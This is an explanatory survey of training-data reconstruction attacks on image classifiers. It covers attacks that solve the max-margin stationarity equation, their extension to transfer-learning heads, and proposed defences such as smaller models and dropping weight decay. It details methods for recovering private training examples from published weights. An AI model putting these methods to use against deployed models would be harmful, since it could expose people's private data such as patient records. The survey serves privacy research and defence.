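# Defences against training-data reconstruction: smaller models, linear heads, larger training sets and dropping weight decay

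## How training examples can be recovered from a model's weights

Training-data reconstruction is the recovery of actual training examples from a trained machine-learning model. A model, such as an image classifier, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train it, a developer collects labelled examples (the training set) and measures the model's mistakes on them with a formula called the loss. The developer then uses a procedure called gradient descent to change the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Developers often publish or sell the trained weights but keep the examples private, assuming that nobody can recover the examples from the weights.

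Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered dozens of recognisable training pictures from the weights of small image classifiers. They give the example of a medical device that contains a model trained on patients' records, where anyone who obtains the weights might also obtain the records. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, extended the attack to transfer learning, a common way of building classifiers in practice. They suggested four simple defences: training a model with fewer parameters, training only a single linear layer, using more training data, or leaving out weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that developers often add to the loss. How much any of these can help depends on what the attacker starts with and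 on the equation that the attack solves.

### What counts as reconstruction

Researchers have not settled on one definition of data reconstruction. Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction: When You See It and When You Don't*, observed that earlier work used several definitions, each tied to its own context. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of ten attacks on image models, also found no agreement on how to measure success. The narrow definition that fits attacks on classifiers is that the attacker recovers actual training examples, either exactly or as close copies. This excludes some related attacks that also reveal something about the training set.

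Membership inference is the best known of these. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines the task as deciding, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training set. The attacker trains imitation models on other data, learns how their outputs on training records differ from their outputs on new ones, and uses those differences to classify records for the target model. Against models trained on 10,000 retail transactions with commercial services, the median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. Such attacks can do real harm, since the presence of a patient's file in a training set may reveal a diagnosis, but the attacker must already have the file. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem.

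Reconstructing a training record is harder than membership inference, which only determines whether a given record was in the training set. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) argue in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that an attacker who can do the first can also do the second. If an attacker knows that one of two candidate records was in the training set, and can rebuild the true one with an error smaller than half the distance between them, the candidate nearer to the rebuilt record must be the true one. A defence that stops membership inference therefore also stops accurate reconstruction by an attacker with the same knowledge. However, a defence can prevent reconstruction without preventing membership inference.

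Model inversion is easy to confuse with reconstruction because it also produces pictures. The attacker searches for an input that maximises the model's output for one class. If the model recognises faces and each class is one person, the result may look like that person. If a class contains varied pictures, the result is a blur of whatever the model associates with the class. Shokri and colleagues point out that neither result is an actual training example. Haim and colleagues compared model inversion with their own attack. On a toy problem with 20 training points, model inversion found 7 and their attack found all 20. On photographs and handwritten digits, model inversion produced noisy class averages.

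Theorists often use the word "memorisation" for something else again, the memorising of labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it informally: a learning algorithm memorises the label $y$ of an example $x$ if the model predicts $y$ on $x$ after training with that example and is unlikely to do so after training without it. Wen and colleagues restate this as a formula. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $D$ and the example $(x_i, y_i)$ in it,

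$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D^{\setminus i})}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $f$ is a model drawn from the training algorithm's possible outputs and $D^{\setminus i}$ is the training set with example $i$ removed. A value near 1 means that the model gets this label right only because it trained on it. In a two-class problem the label is a single bit, so a high value does not imply that anyone could redraw the picture. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, make the same distinction, and add that memorisation of inputs is harder to show, because the only way to show it is to reconstruct some.

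### The weights-only attacker and the informed attacker

The attack of Haim and colleagues is weights-only. The attacker has the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its trained weights, but none of the training examples. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), who study the same attack in *No Prior, No Leakage*, add that the attacker does not know how many training examples there were. This level of access is realistic. Balle and colleagues note that people increasingly publish models online, and that a determined adversary can reverse-engineer a model shipped inside a product. Even someone who can only query a model may in certain cases be able to work out its weights and then attack them.

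An informed attacker knows the trained model, the training algorithm and its settings, and every training example except the one they want to recover. Balle and colleagues, who defined this attacker, also allow some side knowledge about the missing example, such as similar pictures from a public dataset. They concede that the attacker is unrealistic, but chose it because a defence that holds against someone who knows nearly everything will also hold against someone who knows less. The attacker also matches the one implicit in differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one training example alters the distribution of trained models only within a stated bound. The privacy budget sets this bound, and a larger budget means less noise and weaker protection.

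How well a simple defence works depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. Some models, including logistic regression, are hard to attack from the weights alone, but an informed attacker can compute the missing example directly. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker between these two, who knows the weights before and after training. That is plausible when a developer starts from a public model, but less so when the starting weights were random and unpublished.

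### From trained weights back to training examples

The setting is a two-class classifier, a neural network trained on $n$ examples. Each example $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers (for a picture, its pixel values) and has a label $y_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The network turns an input $x$ into a single number $\Phi(\theta; x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its $p$ weights, and the sign of that number is the predicted class. The product $y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i)$, called the example's score here, is positive when the network classifies example $i$ correctly. Training lowers the logistic loss, the sum of $\log(1 + e^{-y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i)})$ over all examples.

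Suppose the network is large enough to classify every training example correctly. Even when it does, the loss is still above zero, because $\log(1+e^{-q})$ keeps falling as the score $q$ grows. Suppose also that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a factor $\alpha > 0$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. Scaling up the weights then raises every score and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training, but their direction, meaning the proportions among them, settles down.

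Many directions classify the whole training set correctly, and gradient descent does not pick among them at random. Haim and colleagues build on a theorem that they credit to two pairs of theorists, Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky. It covers homogeneous networks of ReLU units (units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero) and an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under those conditions the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem

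$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

In words, find the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1. Since scores grow with the weights, this is the same as fixing the size of the weights and making the lowest score as high as possible. The lowest score is the margin. A stationary point need not be the best solution of this problem, but it has to meet a set of conditions named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, and one of them is the stationarity equation:

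$$\theta = \lambda_1 y_1\, g(x_1) + \lambda_2 y_2\, g(x_2) + \dots + \lambda_n y_n\, g(x_n).$$

The left side is the list of trained weights, which the attacker has. On the right, $g(x_i)$, short for $\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta; x_i)$, is the model's gradient at example $i$. It is also a list of $p$ numbers, one per weight, and each gives the rate at which the output on $x_i$ would change with that weight. The label $y_i$ sets the sign of each term, and the coefficient $\lambda_i$, which is zero or larger, measures how much example $i$ contributes. So the trained weights are a weighted sum of the model's gradients at the training examples.

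Most examples may contribute nothing to the sum, because another of the conditions requires $\lambda_i = 0$ whenever the score of example $i$ exceeds 1. The weights could shrink slightly without violating such an example's constraint, so that constraint does not stop them from shrinking. The examples with a score of exactly 1 are the margin examples, which are closest to the classifier's decision boundary (the surface on which its output changes sign). Only their gradients remain in the sum, so an attacker who works from the stationarity equation can expect to recover only these examples.

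A network with one hidden layer makes this concrete. Let hidden unit $j$ have incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$, and leave out bias terms, so that the output is $\sum_j v_j \max(0, w_j^\top x)$. The gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $v_j x$ if the unit is active on $x$, and zero otherwise. The stationarity equation then reads

$$w_j = v_j \sum_{i\,:\,w_j^\top x_i > 0} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i .$$

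Each unit's incoming weights are a combination of margin examples, and units active on different examples have different combinations. The attacker has to separate these examples, and looking at the weights is not enough to do so. When Haim and colleagues displayed the thousand first-layer weight vectors of an image classifier as pictures, at most three or four resembled a training image.

The unmixing is itself an optimisation, run with the weights fixed and the data unknown. The attacker starts from $m$ candidate inputs filled with random noise, gives half of them the label $+1$ and half the label $-1$, assigns random coefficients, and then adjusts inputs and coefficients together to make

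$$\big\lVert\, \theta - \big(\lambda_1 y_1\, g(x_1) + \dots + \lambda_m y_m\, g(x_m)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. Two penalties go on top, one for negative coefficients and one for pixel values outside the permitted range. The attacker does not know $n$, but a generous guess does no damage. Any $m$ of at least $2n$ will do, because a surplus candidate can end with a coefficient of zero or as a duplicate of another. The requirement that margin examples score exactly 1 drops out of the search, since training fixes only the direction of the weights and the actual score at the margin could be any positive number.

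Haim and colleagues offer a counting argument as intuition for why solving the stationarity equation should recover the real data. The equation is a system of $p$ equations, one for each weight, and the unknowns are $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each plus $n$ coefficients. Their standard network for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about 4.07 million weights. With 500 training pictures there are about 1.54 million unknowns. A surplus of equations does not guarantee a unique solution, and Refael and colleagues proved that, without some prior knowledge of the data, many other training sets can satisfy the same equation. The count still helps predict when reconstruction will work. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada and colleagues (2025) used a related attack that also draws on the last layer's starting weights, and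 saw the error begin to fall once that layer had more than about $dn$ parameters. This product of input dimension and number of examples is the reconstruction threshold, above which attackers have recovered whole training sets.

Haim and colleagues first tried the method on 20 points spaced around a circle with alternating labels. The search began from 100 random starting points and recovered all 20 training points, with slight noise. They then trained classifiers on 500 pictures each, to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and odd from even digits in MNIST (handwritten numerals). The classifiers reached 77.6% and 88.0% accuracy on new pictures. The best reconstructions are clearly the training pictures with some noise added, and as the theory predicts, the good ones are of examples on the margin.

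The conditions favoured the attacker. Training ran for a million passes over the data, and the first layer started from unusually small weights, which made the reconstructions much better. The attack still worked after 10,000 passes, after training in small batches, and on a network with bias terms that break the homogeneity assumption. With ordinary starting weights, the researchers showed results only for 10 and 50 training pictures, and the reconstructions were worse. Buzaglo and colleagues later extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes, to a convolutional network trained with weight decay, and to a training set of 5,000. Even so, *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the same conditions to test for membership, describes this family of attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly simple models.

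### Photographs behind a pretrained model

Nobody would deploy a classifier that was trained on 500 thumbnails and is only 78% accurate, so Oz and colleagues turned to transfer learning, the usual approach when data are scarce. The developer freezes a large pretrained model, called the backbone, which turns each picture into a vector of features called an embedding. The developer then trains only a small model, called the head, on the embeddings. The examples at risk are the developer's own, used to train the head, and not the huge collection used to train the backbone.

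The experiments used four popular backbones: ViT, trained on labelled photographs; DINO and DINOv2, trained on photographs without labels; and CLIP, trained on pictures paired with text. Each produces embeddings of 768 numbers. The head had one hidden layer of 500 units and was trained with weight decay. One task was to separate two groups of dishes from the Food-101 dataset, and the other was to separate animals from plants and fungi in iNaturalist. Each training set held 100 pictures, 50 per class, of 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy on new pictures was above 95% for every combination except DINO on the food pictures, which reached 85%. By the counting argument, these heads have more than enough weights for reconstruction, with about 385,000 weights for 76,900 unknowns, or five equations per unknown.

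In the first stage of the attack, the attacker solves the stationarity equation for the head as before, except that the unknown inputs are now embeddings. Between 50 and 100 runs with different settings, each with 500 candidates, yield 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings. In the second stage, the attacker turns embeddings back into pictures. The backbone is public, so the attacker can search for a picture whose embedding points in the same direction as the candidate. The search matches only direction because the first stage often gets an embedding's length badly wrong. To keep the pictures natural-looking, the attacker generates them with an untrained image-generating network and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels.

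This search failed for CLIP, so Oz and colleagues instead used an existing image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. The generator needs embeddings of the correct length. They took this length from the true training embeddings, so in this one respect the CLIP results depend on information that an attacker with only the weights would not have.

Many of the pictures recovered from ViT and DINO closely resemble particular training photographs. Those from DINOv2 were poorer, and those from CLIP often showed the right kind of object but not its appearance. Part of the loss comes from the second stage, which inverts embeddings into pictures. Even when the researchers inverted the genuine embeddings of training photographs, the results differed from the originals, and the attack's output sometimes looked more like these inversions than like the photographs. A better inversion method would therefore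 probably improve the attack with no change to the first stage. The attack also did not depend on excessive training. For a DINO head, the number of good recoveries rose after about 1,000 training steps and began to level off at about 2,000, while accuracy on new pictures was still rising at 10,000.

Inverting one embedding took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, so inverting tens of thousands of candidates was impractical. Earlier work had picked out the good candidates by comparing them with the training set, which a realistic attack could not do. Oz and colleagues noticed that candidates from different runs tend to bunch together around true training embeddings. They grouped 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters by similarity, averaged the members of each of the 45 largest clusters, and inverted only those averages. Many of the resulting pictures match training photographs, even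 though the selection never uses the training set. However, if there are too many clusters, the largest no longer correspond to training examples, and an attacker has no training set to help choose the right number.

### How researchers count successes

A reconstruction is never identical to the original, so every count of recovered examples depends on a threshold. For small pictures, researchers use SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for two identical images. Buzaglo and colleagues call a reconstruction good if its SSIM with the nearest training picture is at least 0.4. They chose this threshold by eye, because pairs scoring above roughly 0.4 look alike, and they acknowledge that no such formula matches human perception perfectly. By this measure, a two-class classifier trained on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures yields 40 good reconstructions, and a ten-class classifier trained on the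 same number yields 101.

Embeddings have no visual structure to compare, so Oz and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. They count a recovery as good above 0.75. They chose this threshold using reconstructions from a classifier trained directly on CIFAR-10 pixels, by looking for the point from which cosine similarity and SSIM rose together. Even on those pictures, the threshold misses some reconstructions with an SSIM above 0.4. Applying it to embeddings is a further extrapolation, because two embeddings with a similarity of 0.75 need not come from pictures that a person would call the same. Oz and colleagues acknowledge that the link to visual quality is unclear.

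Wen and colleagues object more fundamentally to generating a surplus of candidates and keeping those that best match the training set. Haim and colleagues made 100 runs with 1,000 candidates each against a training set of 500, then found the best match for every training picture. This is a fair way to show that the weights contain the pictures, but it overstates what an attacker gets, because an attacker without the training set would have 100,000 images and no way to look up which ones match. By the same method, someone who generated every possible arrangement of pixels would be credited with reconstructing the whole training set. Wen and colleagues would therefore score a set of reconstructions no larger than the training set and chosen without using it. They would report the average distance to the nearest training example and the coverage, meaning the share of the training set that the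 reconstructions match. Coverage is needed because an attack that produced the same training picture repeatedly would have an excellent average distance.

A low count of "good" reconstructions can instead understate how much has leaked. Balle and colleagues treat the threshold for a good reconstruction as a policy question that depends on the harm in the particular application. In their example, a reconstructed photograph of a car has a legible number plate but the wrong background. The owner has lost some privacy, whatever the similarity score. If a defence reduces the count to zero, one attack no longer produces reconstructions that meet one threshold, but partial leaks may remain below it.

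### Where the four defences came from

Oz and colleagues recommended as defences the conditions in which their attack did badly. Two of these, using fewer parameters and using more training data, were suggested by an experiment that varied the head's width and the training set's size. The attack recovered a smaller share of the examples as the head shrank and the training set grew. This agrees with the counting argument, in which parameters supply equations and examples supply unknowns.

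The researchers suggested using a linear head, a single linear layer in place of the 500 hidden units, because their attack did not get good results on one. They suspected that its small number of parameters was the reason. Of the four defences, this is the most convenient for many developers, who already train linear heads because they take little compute to train. The advice to train without weight decay comes from Buzaglo and colleagues, who found that certain amounts of it make a model more vulnerable. Oz and colleagues used weight decay in their experiments because it is common practice, and noted that the attack works much worse without it.

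They warned that smaller models and training without weight decay may both harm generalisation, which is performance on data the model did not train on. They did not raise this concern about larger training sets, though a developer with only 100 medical images may have no more to add.

The other warning was that more advanced attacks might defeat all four defences, and attacks have since improved. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the search's tendency to stall on flat stretches, where small adjustments no longer help. Their method splits a stalled candidate into several slightly different ones that can move apart, and it improved the results of several existing attacks. Tansley and colleagues use the fact that real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. They estimate those directions from the change in the first layer's weights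 during training and search only along them, which worked better than the unrestricted search on CIFAR-10. For a simplified network in which only the last layer trains, they also proved that the width sufficient for recovery depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, not on the full input dimension $d$. An attacker who knows the starting weights and searches in fewer dimensions may therefore be able to recover data from a model too small for the 2024 attack.

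## Using fewer parameters

A smaller model gives the attacker fewer equations. By the counting argument, recovery should become harder as the ratio of equations to unknowns, $p/n(d+1)$, falls, especially once it drops below 1. Oz and colleagues tested this by training two-class heads with 50 to 2,000 hidden units on training sets of 10 to 2,000 food pictures.

### Recovery from narrow and wide heads

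A head with $W$ hidden units that takes embeddings of 768 numbers has $768W$ weights and $W$ biases in its first layer, and $W$ weights and one bias in its second. Its $770W + 1$ parameters give one equation each, and $n$ training pictures give $769n$ unknowns. Since 770 and 769 are nearly equal, there are almost exactly $W/n$ equations per unknown. The table shows how many training embeddings Oz and colleagues recovered with a cosine similarity above 0.75.

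| Hidden units | Parameters | 10 pictures | 50 pictures | 100 pictures | 300 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38,501 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 100 | 77,001 | 10 | 33 | 22 | 3 |
| 500 | 385,001 | 10 | 50 | 73 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 770,001 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 1,540,001 | 10 | 49 | 90 | 108 |

The column for 100 pictures supports the counting argument. With 500 hidden units there are about 5 equations per unknown, and the attack recovered 73% of the pictures. With 50 units there is half an equation per unknown, and it recovered 6%.

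Comparisons across columns give much less support to the idea that recovery depends on the number of equations per unknown. A head with 50 units trained on 10 pictures also has about 5 equations per unknown, but the attack recovered all 10 pictures. A head with 2,000 units trained on 300 pictures has 6.7 equations per unknown, and the attack recovered only 36% of the pictures. When the number of units equals the number of pictures, the ratio is always about 1, yet the share recovered was 40% for 50 pictures, 22% for 100 and under 3% for 500.

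Part of the difference may come from the search rather than from the information in the weights. A larger training set gives the search more examples to separate. Oz and colleagues also report using 500 candidates per run for each trained model, fewer than the recommended $2n$ once the training set size $n$ exceeds 250 pictures.

A ratio below 1 does not guarantee safety either. Shen and colleagues note that recovery is impossible in general with fewer equations than unknowns, but six pictures were still recovered from the head with half an equation per unknown. One likely reason is that the count of unknowns includes every training example, while only margin examples appear in the stationarity equation. If 40 of the 100 pictures were on the margin, the same head would have 1.25 equations per relevant unknown. A recovery also does not have to be exact to count as good.

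For a fixed training set, the ratio predicts whether recovery rises or falls as the head shrinks, but not the share of pictures recovered, so a developer cannot use it to choose a safe width. With only 10 training pictures, cutting the width by a factor of 40 protected none of them.

### When extra equations add no information

The counting argument treats each equation as new information, which it may not be. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network that has no nonlinearity, so that its output is $a^\top W x$. Writing $w_j$ for the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$, the stationarity equation gives

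$$w_j = a_j \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i .$$

Each hidden unit adds $d$ equations, but the sum on the right is the same for every unit, so a network with a million hidden units would reveal the same vector as a network with one. That vector is a weighted sum of the margin examples, and the equations give no way to separate them. If each hidden unit squares its input, the equations reveal only the matrix $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i x_i^\top$, which still does not identify the individual examples.

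Shen and colleagues proved that if the units instead raise their inputs to the third power or higher, the equations almost always determine the margin examples, provided that the examples are independent and have length 1 and that the network is wide enough. For cubes, their proof requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ hidden units for embeddings of $d$ numbers, or 295,296 when $d = 768$.

The heads in the experiment above used ReLU units, which the theorem does not cover, and they leaked pictures with as few as 50 units. The theorem helps explain why nonlinearity matters to the attacker, but its width condition is sufficient, not necessary, so it is little help in judging which models are safe.

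### Very wide networks

The first proof that an attacker can recover a whole training set concerned infinitely wide networks. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, assumed an attacker who has the network's starting weights as well as its trained ones. Training used the squared error between outputs and labels. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little that the model's gradients barely change during training. The total change in the weights is then a weighted sum of the starting gradients at the training examples:

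$$\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{start}} = \alpha_1 \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta_{\text{start}}; x_1) + \dots + \alpha_n \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta_{\text{start}}; x_n).$$

This resembles the stationarity equation but is not restricted to margin examples. Loo and colleagues proved that, in the infinite-width limit and with all inputs scaled to length 1, only the true training set solves it exactly.

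They then attacked ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units. For a network with 1,024 units per layer, trained on 200 handwritten digits, about 80 reconstructions were good before the quality fell sharply. They almost always recovered more from wider networks. The 1,024-unit network has about 1.85 million parameters for 157,000 unknowns, so here too, nearly 12 equations per unknown were not enough for full recovery.

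*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) used the same attack as a baseline and found an even steeper effect of width. The attack recovered 95.2% of the training set at a width of 4,096 and 23.2% at 1,024. By a second measure of success, the figures were 94.4% and 0.4%.

Some of the protection in narrower networks came from a weakness in this attack. The networks' gradients change during training, so an equation built from the starting gradients fits them less well. Loo and colleagues found that reconstruction error rose as the gradients changed more. They recovered more pictures at the same width when they trained a simplified version of each network whose gradients stay fixed. An attack that accounted for the changing gradients might also recover more pictures from ordinary narrow networks. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 method that simulates training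 for this purpose.

### The reconstruction threshold

Unlike infinite width, the reconstruction threshold of about $dn$ parameters gives a developer a number to stay below. The theory behind it, in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, concerns a random-features model, a simplified two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. This layer turns an input $x$ into $p$ features, $\varphi(x)$, by multiplying it by a random matrix and applying a nonlinear function to each entry. The output is $\varphi(x)^\top\theta$, and training adjusts only the $p$ weights in $\theta$. Theorists like this model because they can change $p$ without changing the data.

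The model can fit all its training labels once $p$ reaches about $n$, because $n$ labels impose only $n$ conditions on the weights. Recovering the inputs takes far more parameters. Iurada and colleagues trained random-features models on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, each with 3,072 numbers. The training error vanished at around 100 parameters, but the reconstruction error stayed high until $p$ was of the order of $dn$, which is 307,200. With ten times that many parameters, the attack recovered all 100 pictures, and they looked the same as the originals. With a different random seed, some came out as photographic negatives, which the theory predicts for ReLU features. Adding a second nonlinear function eliminated the negatives.

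The proof starts from the fact that the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. They therefore lie in the subspace that these $n$ vectors span. Suppose that an attacker finds $n$ candidate inputs whose feature vectors span the same subspace. The features of any candidate $\hat{x}$ are then a combination of the training features:

$$\varphi(\hat{x}) = a_1\varphi(x_1) + \dots + a_n\varphi(x_n).$$

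If the features were linear, this would not help, because a blend of two training examples would satisfy the equation as well as either example alone. With nonlinear features, the features of a blend differ from a blend of the two examples' features. The proof compares the nonlinear parts of the two sides of the equation and shows that they can match only if $\hat{x}$ is close to a single training example. This has to hold for every possible $\hat{x}$ at once. The random error in the comparison is of order $\sqrt{dn/p}$, up to logarithmic factors, so it is negligible only when $p$ is much larger than $dn$.

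The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, that they all have the same length, and that $n$ is at most on the order of $d$. It also requires a smooth nonlinear function with certain technical properties, which ReLU lacks. The theorem does not fully establish that an attack would work. It shows that each candidate is close to some training example, but Iurada and colleagues ruled out duplicate candidates only for training sets of two. It also assumes that the attacker knows the whole subspace, although the trained weights give only one vector in it. In the experiments, a search starting from this vector still found the whole subspace once $p$ had passed $dn$.

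In networks that Iurada and colleagues trained in full, the attack fits only the change in the last layer's weights, and the threshold applies to the number of parameters in that layer. The threshold appeared in two-layer networks and residual networks (deep networks with shortcuts between layers), each trained on 10 pictures, and in a vision transformer trained on 5. For a two-layer network trained on 100 pictures, with $4dn$ parameters in its last layer, the reconstructions looked identical to the originals by eye. That network would need about 123,000 hidden units, far more than are needed to classify 100 small pictures.

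A network with a small last layer can still be vulnerable to reconstruction, so a developer who wants to keep a model below the threshold should count all the parameters that training changes. In the transfer-learning attack, Oz and colleagues recovered 73 of 100 embeddings from a two-class head with 500 hidden units. The head's last layer has only 500 weights, far fewer than the $dn$ of 76,800 for 100 embeddings, but the attack also uses the 384,000 weights in the first layer.

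Pruning deletes weights after training, which reduces the number of parameters without the need to design a smaller model. Iurada and colleagues tested it on random-features models trained on synthetic data, using a method that deletes the weights whose removal increases the training error least. They could still recover the training data, but the original model had to be larger than without pruning, and heavier pruning raised this threshold further. They did not prune the other networks in their experiments, so the size of the effect on a real classifier is unknown.

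### Between fitting the labels and giving up the whole set

A model with more than $n$ but fewer than $dn$ parameters can fit its labels and may still resist full reconstruction, though there is little theory about this range. For 100 embeddings of 768 numbers, the range runs from 100 to 76,800 parameters, so it includes heads that a developer might use.

Iurada and colleagues "cautiously suspect" that a weights-only attacker cannot recover the whole training set when $p$ is far below $dn$, because at a fixed numerical precision the inputs take up bits in proportion to $dn$ and the weights hold bits in proportion to $p$. This gives only an order of magnitude, since a 32-bit weight has room for four 8-bit pixel values. It also treats every pixel as separate information, but photographs compress well, so an attacker with good prior knowledge of what they look like might need fewer bits from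 the weights.

The storage argument also does not rule out leaks of individual examples, because a model much too small to hold the whole training set can still hold a few members of it. Iurada and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to memorise outliers. They leave open whether examples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which their proof excludes, leak before $p$ reaches $dn$. Such early leakage is plausible, because Loo and colleagues found that the pictures easiest to reconstruct with their attack tend to be outliers. It would be a serious problem for a medical model, where an unusual record may be both the easiest to recover and the easiest to link to a patient.

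The threshold offers no protection against an informed attacker, who can recover the missing example from some models within this range.

### Data that vary in fewer directions

Tansley and colleagues closed part of the gap between the theorem and the attack. They proved that if a random-features model of finite width is wide enough, an attacker who solves the reconstruction problem exactly from the weights alone will, with high probability, find a close match for every training example. Closer matches require greater width. The proof assumes a bounded activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and training examples that all contribute to the weights and are some distance apart.

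The width in the theorem is very large. Apart from constants and a logarithm, it grows in proportion to

$$d \cdot \frac{(\lVert\alpha\rVert_1 + \lVert\hat\alpha\rVert_1)^4}{c^4},$$

where $\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$ is the total size of the true coefficients in the weighted sum, $\lVert\hat\alpha\rVert_1$ is the same total for the coefficients that the attack finds, and $c$ is a lower limit on the size of each true coefficient. If all of the coefficients had size $c$, the fraction would equal $16n^4$, or 1.6 billion for 100 examples. Experiments succeed at far smaller widths, so a model that falls short of this guarantee is not thereby safe.

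Data that lie in a subspace of only $r$ dimensions are a bigger worry for this defence, because $r$ then replaces $d$ in the guarantee. Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 synthetic examples of 60 numbers each that varied in only 30 directions. A search confined to those directions succeeded with about half the width that the unrestricted search needed.

Small real training sets also have this structure, because $n$ examples span at most $n$ directions. A set of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 numbers per picture but spans at most 100 dimensions. An attacker who knows these dimensions can describe the pictures with 10,000 numbers instead of 307,200. So a model that is small compared with $dn$ may still be large compared with $rn$.

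This shortcut requires the starting weights, and a first layer with fewer than $r$ units cannot reveal all $r$ directions. The advantage also depends on which weights the attack fits. In the synthetic test, the search used only the last layer. When the search used both layers of a network trained on 10 CIFAR-10 pictures, the unrestricted version did about as well as the restricted one, probably because the changes in the first layer already lie in the right subspace, so fitting them steers the search there.

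### The cost in accuracy

Oz and colleagues warned of a loss of generalisation but did not measure it. They report accuracy on new pictures only for heads with 500 hidden units, so their experiment compares leakage across widths but not accuracy. Iurada and colleagues report reconstruction errors but no accuracy on new data, as do Tansley and colleagues.

Loo and colleagues made the closest measurement, comparing ordinary networks with infinitely wide ones after training both on 500 pictures. The ordinary networks reached 92.9% accuracy on handwritten digits and 75.1% on photographs, while the infinitely wide ones reached 93.2% and 75.4%. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so beyond some width, extra parameters added almost no accuracy on these tasks. The comparison does not show how narrow a network can be before its accuracy suffers.

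A head on a frozen backbone may lose less accuracy when shrunk than a network trained from scratch, since the backbone has already extracted the useful features. Many developers use linear heads, which they would probably not do if small heads were much less accurate. But this evidence is indirect, and it may not apply to tasks unlike those the backbone was trained for. Researchers could settle the question just by reporting each head's test accuracy next to the number of pictures recovered from it.

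Using a smaller model often does not reduce overfitting. As a model grows, its error on new data may first fall, then rise to a peak near the size at which it can just fit all its training labels, and then fall again. This pattern, called double descent, occurs in random-features models. Shrinking a very large model can therefore move it back towards the peak and make its predictions worse.

The double-descent peak is far below the reconstruction threshold, which helps the defence. In the random-features experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the peak should occur at about 100 parameters, where the model begins to fit all its labels, while the threshold is about 307,200. A model with 30,000 parameters would be at about a tenth of the threshold and still be 300 times larger than the model at the peak. It might be somewhat less accurate than a model with millions of parameters, but it could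 avoid the worst of double descent. In networks with several trained layers, the location of the peak is harder to predict from the number of parameters.

Using fewer parameters may also make a model less robust to deliberately altered inputs. Iurada and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a model needs many more than $dn$ parameters to fit its training labels smoothly, meaning that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. A model that fits its labels less smoothly is easier to fool with tiny alterations. If reconstruction and robustness require the same number of parameters, a model too small for its training set to be reconstructed may also be too small to resist such alterations.

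### Model size and membership inference

Researchers have studied the effect of model size on membership inference more thoroughly than its effect on reconstruction. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a form of linear regression, models with far more parameters than examples become easier to attack as they grow. The model is trained on $n$ examples using $p > n$ of the available input features, and has the smallest weights that fit the training labels exactly. The attacker sees an input and the model's prediction for it, but not the true label, and has to guess whether the input was in the training set.

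For a training input, the prediction equals the training label, so the spread of predictions on training inputs does not depend on $p$. For new inputs, the spread shrinks as $p$ grows. In a very large model, predictions on new inputs are all close to zero, so an attacker can recognise a training example by a prediction far from zero. Tan and colleagues measure success as the attacker's true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which approaches 1, the maximum, as $p$ becomes much larger than $n$.

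As the model shrinks, the attacker's advantage falls until it disappears when $p$ is about $2n$, where the two spreads are equal, then rises again as $p$ falls towards $n$. A developer could in theory aim for $2n$, but models with so few extra parameters make larger errors on new data, and people rarely use them. Tan and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, removing parameters gives exactly the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy as keeping them all and adding random noise to the predictions.

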